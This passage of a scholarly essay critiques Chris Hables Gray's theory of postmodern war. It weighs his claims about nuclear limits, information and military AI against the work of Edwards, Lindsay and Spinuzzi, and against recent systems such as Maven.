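Limited wars were common long before 1945. European monarchs in the eighteenth century often fought for a province and then made peace, and Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea in the 1850s without trying to destroy it. Gray accounts for this in the 1998 essay, where he describes the limited and proxy conflicts of the Cold War as "returns to older forms of war". So his claim has to be that leaders had a new reason to hold back, since an all-out war could now kill everybody.

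People have also long hoped that technology would limit war. Dunlap (1999), in *Technology*, quotes the poet John Donne, who said in 1621 that artillery had made wars shorter and less bloody. Thomas Edison said in 1922 that nations could make war impossible by continuing to experiment with weapons.

Large wars since 1945 are a harder test of Gray's theory. The Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988 killed hundreds of thousands of people, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a war of trenches and massed artillery. Gray wrote in 1997 that large-scale war "could always break out", and that nuclear weapons limit confrontations between nuclear powers. Neither Iran nor Iraq had such weapons, so their war does not contradict him. The war in Ukraine fits quite well. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes Russian nuclear threats looming over the war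 throughout, and the NATO countries armed Ukraine but did not send their own armies to fight Russia. But the limiting effect of nuclear weapons explains only how nuclear powers treat each other, while Gray uses "postmodern war" for war in general since 1945.

The word "limited" can also mislead. *No More Heroes*, a book on psychiatry in war, argues that conventional war is now as far beyond the Second World War in lethality as that war was beyond Waterloo. A war can have limited aims and still destroy the country where it takes place. Gray seems to recognise this. According to a Publishers Weekly review of his book, he argues that attempts to manage war scientifically end up conflating total and limited war. That may be true, but it blurs the distinction his two periods depend on.

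Gray goes too far in ruling out military victory in postmodern war. Spinuzzi's list of the book's traits of postmodern war includes that its main moral justification is now peace, that many targets are off limits, and that "wars can only be won politically". Gray repeats the last claim in his book about Gaza, *AI, Sacred Violence, and War* (2025), where he writes that postmodern war "precludes military victories". But India defeated Pakistan in two weeks in 1971, and Bangladesh became independent. Britain retook the Falklands by force in 1982. A safer claim is that military victory has become hard to achieve against an enemy who can wait.

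In his 1994 article, Gray argues that the changes in war since 1945 include an "appropriate-technology" style of fighting, also called people's war, which can beat computerised armies "under the right conditions". This matters to his whole case, because if information decided wars, the side with the computers would win them. Vietnam is the natural example for him, and the North Vietnamese did fool the sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail with decoys, but they took Saigon in 1975 with tanks and regular divisions. Afghanistan fits the claim better, since the Taliban outlasted a far better-equipped American force and returned to power in 2021. Gray does not say in the article what the right conditions are, which makes the claim hard to refute.

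Guerrillas also use modern technology. Gray's examples in the book include rebels in the Caucasus linked by mobile phone and the Zapatistas in Mexico, who combined traditional tactics with "cyber-guerrilla" ones. According to *War in (Another) New Context*, another writer, Kober, calls technology "a force multiplier for the weak", reversing a common Pentagon claim about technology.

### "The Crisis of InfoWar"

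The 1998 essay condenses Gray's argument into two paradoxes. The first is that modern war became a system for waging total war and then made it impossible to wage at full strength, because the result would be an apocalypse. The second is that both modern and postmodern war depend on manipulating information, but "we don't really know what information is".

He has a reasonable point about the second. The standard theory of information, which the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948, measures how much a message narrows down the possibilities. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so if an aircraft is equally likely to be climbing or descending, the word "descending" carries one bit, whether or not it is true. Shannon left meaning out on purpose, because a telephone line has to transmit lies as accurately as facts, but a commander cares mostly about what a message means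 and whether it is true. The petty officer on the *Vincennes* who kept calling out that the airliner was descending supplied plenty of information in Shannon's sense, although the airliner was climbing.

Gray then charges that InfoWar doctrine is "almost totally unaffected" by what scientists already know about the limits of information. He cites results from mathematics and physics, but many of them do not support the charge. Kurt Gödel, whom Gray calls "Hans", proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Neither result affects whether a sensor can distinguish a truck from a decoy. Gray also asserts that "encryption always trumps decryption", although the British built Colossus to attack a German cipher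 and succeeded.

Gray's better argument comes from Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who worked on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Bateson held that part of a system cannot fully understand the whole. A headquarters has this problem because it is part of the battle it is trying to model, and so is an enemy who is watching it. Once the North Vietnamese knew what the sensors detected, more sensors could produce more false reports of trucks. Gray adds that small events in complex systems can have enormous effects, which makes such systems impossible to control and often impossible to predict.

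Some of this was already familiar to soldiers. Gray himself cites Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, on the "fog of war", and says that Sun Tzu and all the great theorists since have understood that nobody can have perfect information in war. That makes his phrase "almost totally unaffected" seem exaggerated, and he cites InfoWar documents without quoting the passages that would prove it. But *War Becoming Phantasmal*, from the US Marine Corps University, makes a similar complaint, saying that Western militaries are still committed to a "Newtonian-style worldview" despite complexity science's account of war.

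## Where other scholars agree and disagree with Gray

### What the computer metaphor did

Paul Edwards starts from nearly the same premise as Gray. In the 1995 article, Edwards argues that understanding computers as tools also requires understanding "their roles as cultural metaphors". Edwards cites the dissertation, and two of the rival names for postmodern war that Gray lists in the book, "high-technology war" and "technological war", come from Edwards. Because the two men read each other's work and trained in the same programme, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between strangers would be, and their differences are more informative.

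Edwards describes two discourses, one of which he calls the "closed world". He takes the term from Sherman Hawkins, a critic who used it for Shakespeare plays set inside a castle or walled city, where the typical plot is a siege. Edwards applies it to the whole planet. After 1945 American leaders saw the globe as a single scene of struggle between capitalism and communism, and they took on the job of managing it. Computers ran the air defences, satellites and guided missiles that this job required. They also represented "total oversight", which made managing the world look possible.

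Edwards's "cyborg discourse", the habit of describing computers as minds and minds as computers, covers psychologists, hackers and cinema audiences, while Gray's cyborg is usually somebody who works for the armed forces. Edwards traces this habit partly to the Second World War, when engineers had to fit human gunners into anti-aircraft weapons and psychologists studied the listener as a component in a communications circuit. This work led researchers towards theories of intelligence and language that would apply to both brains and machines. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Edwards thinks Turing was right, and points out that "smart weapons" and "expert systems" were everyday phrases by the late 1980s.

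The two books also differ in scope. The ten chapters of *The Closed World* (Edwards, 1996) are mostly about the United States and the Cold War, and three of them cover wartime psychology, theories of cognition and the making of AI. Gray begins his history of modern war in the 1500s and ends with plans for the next century. Edwards is therefore more useful on how military work changed ideas outside the armed forces, while Gray is more useful on guerrillas, Bosnia and the future of war.

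Gray did much of his research through letters and archives. In the 1995 article, Edwards relies more on other historians and on films and novels. He compares the real control room in Thailand that ran Igloo White with the underground command post in *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenage hacker and a military computer nearly start a nuclear war. A film can show which images the public had in mind, but not whether anyone in the Pentagon acted on them. Gray's letters are at least direct evidence of contact between writers and officers.

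Gray wants to help end war, while Edwards wants to show that beliefs about mind and selfhood are "political constructs". Their discussions of the 1991 war over Kuwait show this difference. Gray looks at how the coalition fought and sees a repeat of Vietnam. Edwards looks at the television audience, which watched General Norman Schwarzkopf's videotapes of laser-guided bombs hitting buildings in Baghdad. Viewers followed a bomb to its target and felt powerful, although they could only watch.

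Edwards also gives a reason, apparently without meaning to, to doubt Gray's decision to call war since 1945 postmodern. He describes 1950s America as having a "totalizing modernist obsession with planning", and includes military power among the things it hoped to plan. If the wish to control events by calculation is modernist, then the Pentagon's faith in computers is a reason to call such war more modern instead. Gray could reply that nuclear weapons made the break. But then the name depends on nuclear weapons, and the importance of information, which he considers the central sign of the postmodern, does little to support it.

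Jon Lindsay, who studies military information systems, explains the record with hardly any reference to metaphor. His *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) draws on economists' distinction between prediction, which fills in missing information, and judgment, which decides what matters. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. As machine learning makes prediction easier, organisations need more of what complements it, namely good data and agreed judgments.

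Data and agreed judgments depend on institutions, meaning shared rules, standards and routines. A ride-sharing company has standard maps, records of earlier trips and a clear idea of what counts as a successful trip. An army at war has few comparable cases to learn from, an enemy who wants to deceive it, and political leaders who may disagree about the war's aims. Lindsay concludes that people can automate a military task to the extent that institutions have already made it stable. He expects the best results in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis.

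To support this, he compares war with eight conditions for successful machine learning, taken from a 2017 article by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include large sets of examples, clear feedback and a problem that does not change quickly. War rarely meets them. If AI speeds war up, as many people expect, the problem will change faster and the AI will have more trouble learning it. One of the eight conditions, that the task must not need long chains of reasoning, reflected the limits of machines in 2017 and now matters much less. But the conditions about data, feedback and stability depend on war itself, so better models do not remove them.

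Lindsay's main historical source is David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a Star Wars advisory panel and published his objections in 1985. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable only because programmers repair it in the field. In Vietnam, they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. The war Star Wars was meant for would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for repairs. Parnas also complained that people had told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. Something similar happened with SAGE and the Strategic Computing Program.

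Lindsay's theory explains why airline booking systems succeeded, and Gray's does not. Their designers borrowed from SAGE and also treated the work as information processing. The systems succeeded because airlines agreed on what a reservation was and nobody was trying to jam the network. If the computer metaphor had been the mistake, it should have misled the airlines as well. But Lindsay needs a way to measure how stable a task is before anyone tries to automate it. Without one, he could explain any failure afterwards by saying that the institutions were too weak. His list of promising tasks helps, because it commits him to predictions in advance.

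Gray better explains why the Pentagon kept buying such systems. Lindsay attributes this mainly to money and the interests of contractors and the armed services, but he adds that science fiction about robot wars makes AI easier to sell. Gray made much the same argument about missile defence in 1994. The two accounts are reasonably compatible if the metaphor helps explain what planners wanted and the institutions help explain whether it worked.

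### How carefully Gray reads

Spinuzzi has a lower opinion of Gray's scholarship, and writes of the 1997 book that "rage makes people careless". His charges are only about the book, and one of them cannot apply to the dissertation because it concerns a word that RAND analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt introduced two years after Gray graduated.

Spinuzzi says that Gray confuses "netwar", a term from Arquilla and Ronfeldt's *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), with network-centric warfare, the doctrine of linking ships, aircraft and troops so that they share one picture of the battle. The dates are a problem for this criticism as worded, because the doctrine became widely known only in 1998, the year after Gray's book. Gray may still have misread "netwar" as meaning networked armed forces, when Arquilla and Ronfeldt meant conflict over what a society knows and believes. But his opening chapter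 lists "cyberwar" and "netwar" as separate names, both from their article, so he knew that they had proposed two ideas.

Gray's main criticism of the article is only partly fair. He accuses those who promote cyberwar of believing that war can be managed scientifically. Arquilla and Ronfeldt are certainly optimistic, imagining small, mobile forces defeating large, dug-in ones with few deaths on either side. But they want information systems "decentralized to allow tactical initiatives", which is very different from Robert McNamara choosing targets in North Vietnam from an office in Washington. They also want central commanders to have an unequalled view of the whole, and Gray's criticism of that is sound.

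Spinuzzi's criticism of Gray is stronger on the subject of Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science. According to Spinuzzi, Gray criticises Latour for claiming that nonhumans should have rights as humans do. Latour usually argued that an account of why something happened should include the machines and objects involved as well as the people. Gray's reading probably had some basis, because Latour also proposed a "parliament of things", in which scientists and others would speak for objects, but this falls well short of giving objects rights.

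Spinuzzi says that Gray "scoffs" at the threat of missiles from poorer countries and treats it as an excuse for larger military budgets. By 2010, Spinuzzi could point to the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. His case grew stronger in 2017, when North Korea, one of Khan's customers, tested an intercontinental missile. But in his first chapter, Gray warns that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have reached dozens of states and even "grouplets". He seems to have taken the danger seriously but doubted the Pentagon's motives for talking about it. That position is defensible, though he was wrong if he also thought that no poor country could threaten the United States.

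Spinuzzi also makes a mistake when he responds to Gray's complaint that AI researchers failed to learn from the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture in which the warrior Arjuna hesitates before a battle. Spinuzzi says its central message is that Arjuna should set his conscience aside and kill "for the glory of Shiva", but the god who advises Arjuna is Krishna, whom Hindus generally regard as a form of Vishnu. The mistake does not defeat Spinuzzi's objection, since Krishna does tell Arjuna to fight. But Gandhi and others read the battle as a struggle within the self, so it is not absurd for a critic of weapons to recommend the book.

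A more damaging example is Gray's use of a quotation from the owner of the New England Patriots, an American football team, to support the claim that people describe weapons as male and the enemy as female. The quotation is poor evidence of what soldiers think, and the 1994 article similarly claims more than its evidence supports.

Spinuzzi thinks Gray's list of the traits of postmodern war makes sense and fits later work on "fourth-generation warfare", the theory that armies now mostly face opponents who attack their political will. He gives the Predator drone as an example of what Gray meant by war becoming "cyborgian". He also suggests comparing the book with *The Shield of Achilles* by Philip Bobbitt, who treats the wars between 1914 and 1990 as one "Long War". Spinuzzi sees possible common ground, but Gray puts a break at 1945, within Bobbitt's period.

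Francis Beer reviewed Gray's book for the *American Political Science Review* in 1997, so it reached political scientists. The same year, a *Publishers Weekly* reviewer warned that few people would get through its vocabulary. The reviewer thought the book was best on how the American armed forces developed their ideas of planning and management after the Second World War, the part closest to the dissertation's subject. The reviewer was less impressed by Gray's conclusion that people can dismantle war by changing how they talk about it and act towards it, and compared this to the 1960s slogan "give peace a chance".

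### Whether military AI failed

In the 1998 essay, Gray wrote that the American military had tried since the 1970s to apply AI to battle "with no success". This was too harsh even then, though less so if "battle" means combat alone. During the build-up to the 1991 war, American planners used DART, a program that DARPA had helped to fund, to schedule the transport of troops and cargo to the Gulf. DARPA later said that DART had repaid its entire investment in AI. The agency had an interest in saying so, but the program did help. This example also fits Lindsay's theory, since moving cargo is among the most stable wartime tasks.

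The verdict also depends on what counts as AI, because AI will always appear to have failed if people stop calling a method AI once it works. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues trace military decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Many people would now call such programs ordinary software. A similar dispute arose in 1988, when some AI researchers denied that the *Vincennes* had any AI on board.

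Gray's statement is now out of date. The best-known American example is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which helps staff combine intelligence and manage a battle. More than 100,000 personnel use the system, according to a Pentagon official cited in September by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

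Much of the growth is away from the battlefield. Maven now helps with logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to remarks by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that Jane Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the same official as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems. Lindsay would have expected AI to do well in such work. But the project started with drone footage and was used for budgeting only later, so the armed forces clearly did not begin by confining AI to the safest tasks.

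A large number of users shows that the armed forces have adopted a system, not that it helps them fight. The Air Force also had impressive numbers for Igloo White. Independent evidence on results is scarcer and less favorable. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that the AI had reduced that harm. The increase counts against the promise that better information makes bombing more humane, although it does not prove that the software was to blame, because commanders may have been striking more often or under looser rules.

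Other armed forces have gone further in some respects. Israel has used decision-support systems that recommend targets in Gaza. Full autonomy was still an aim in Ukraine in June 2025, when the deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the *Guardian*, "We strive for full autonomy" (quoted in *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*). The American company Clearview AI has offered Ukraine a facial-recognition system built on 2 billion pictures from Russian social media, though Wood and colleagues consider its reliability unclear. They also discuss "last mile" guidance, which lets a weapon finish its attack after it loses contact with its operator.

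Wood and colleagues use this variety to argue that people should stop making general claims about "AI". A program that finds vehicles in photographs has different weaknesses from one that writes briefings, so we can learn little about one from the failure of the other. This is a good objection to Gray's 1998 sentence, and it applies equally to anyone who takes Maven's success as proof that military AI in general works.

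Gray also claimed, in 1997, that war "is not a science; it cannot be controlled". This claim does not depend on how capable the machines are. Better AI may give a commander more control over where a bomb lands, but the course of a war is harder to control because the enemy resists that control and can use AI too. The pilots who fooled the radar in DARPA's example would have needed a different trick against a better radar, and a computer might have helped them find one.

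The war in Ukraine offers some support for this. By the time Fedorov spoke, both sides had been using drones in enormous numbers for years, and neither could force the other to stop. But Ukraine is only one war, and a large technical lead on one side might have produced a different result. Gray's wording is also too absolute, since governments do control wars to some extent. By his own account, the nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with each other since 1945.

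Lindsay reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, which is that war settles disputes partly because it causes losses, and a state that accepts losses shows how much it cares. If a state sends robots instead, it can kill without suffering losses, so its enemy may doubt its resolve and fight on. Lindsay expects automation to bring long, limited and complicated conflicts, which sounds much like Gray's postmodern war. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay that cites Lindsay, recommends that governments be more careful about using unmanned weapons to justify having fewer troops.

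*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) agrees with Gray that technology has not changed the nature of war as a violent human activity, but it disagrees with him about the history. It describes AI as the latest step in a long movement away from the people weapons harm, which began with long-range artillery and continued with strategic bombing, so on this account 1945 was not much of a break.

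In the 2025 book, Gray claims that postmodern war rules out military victory. That does not follow from the claim about control, because an army can win a war it could never control.
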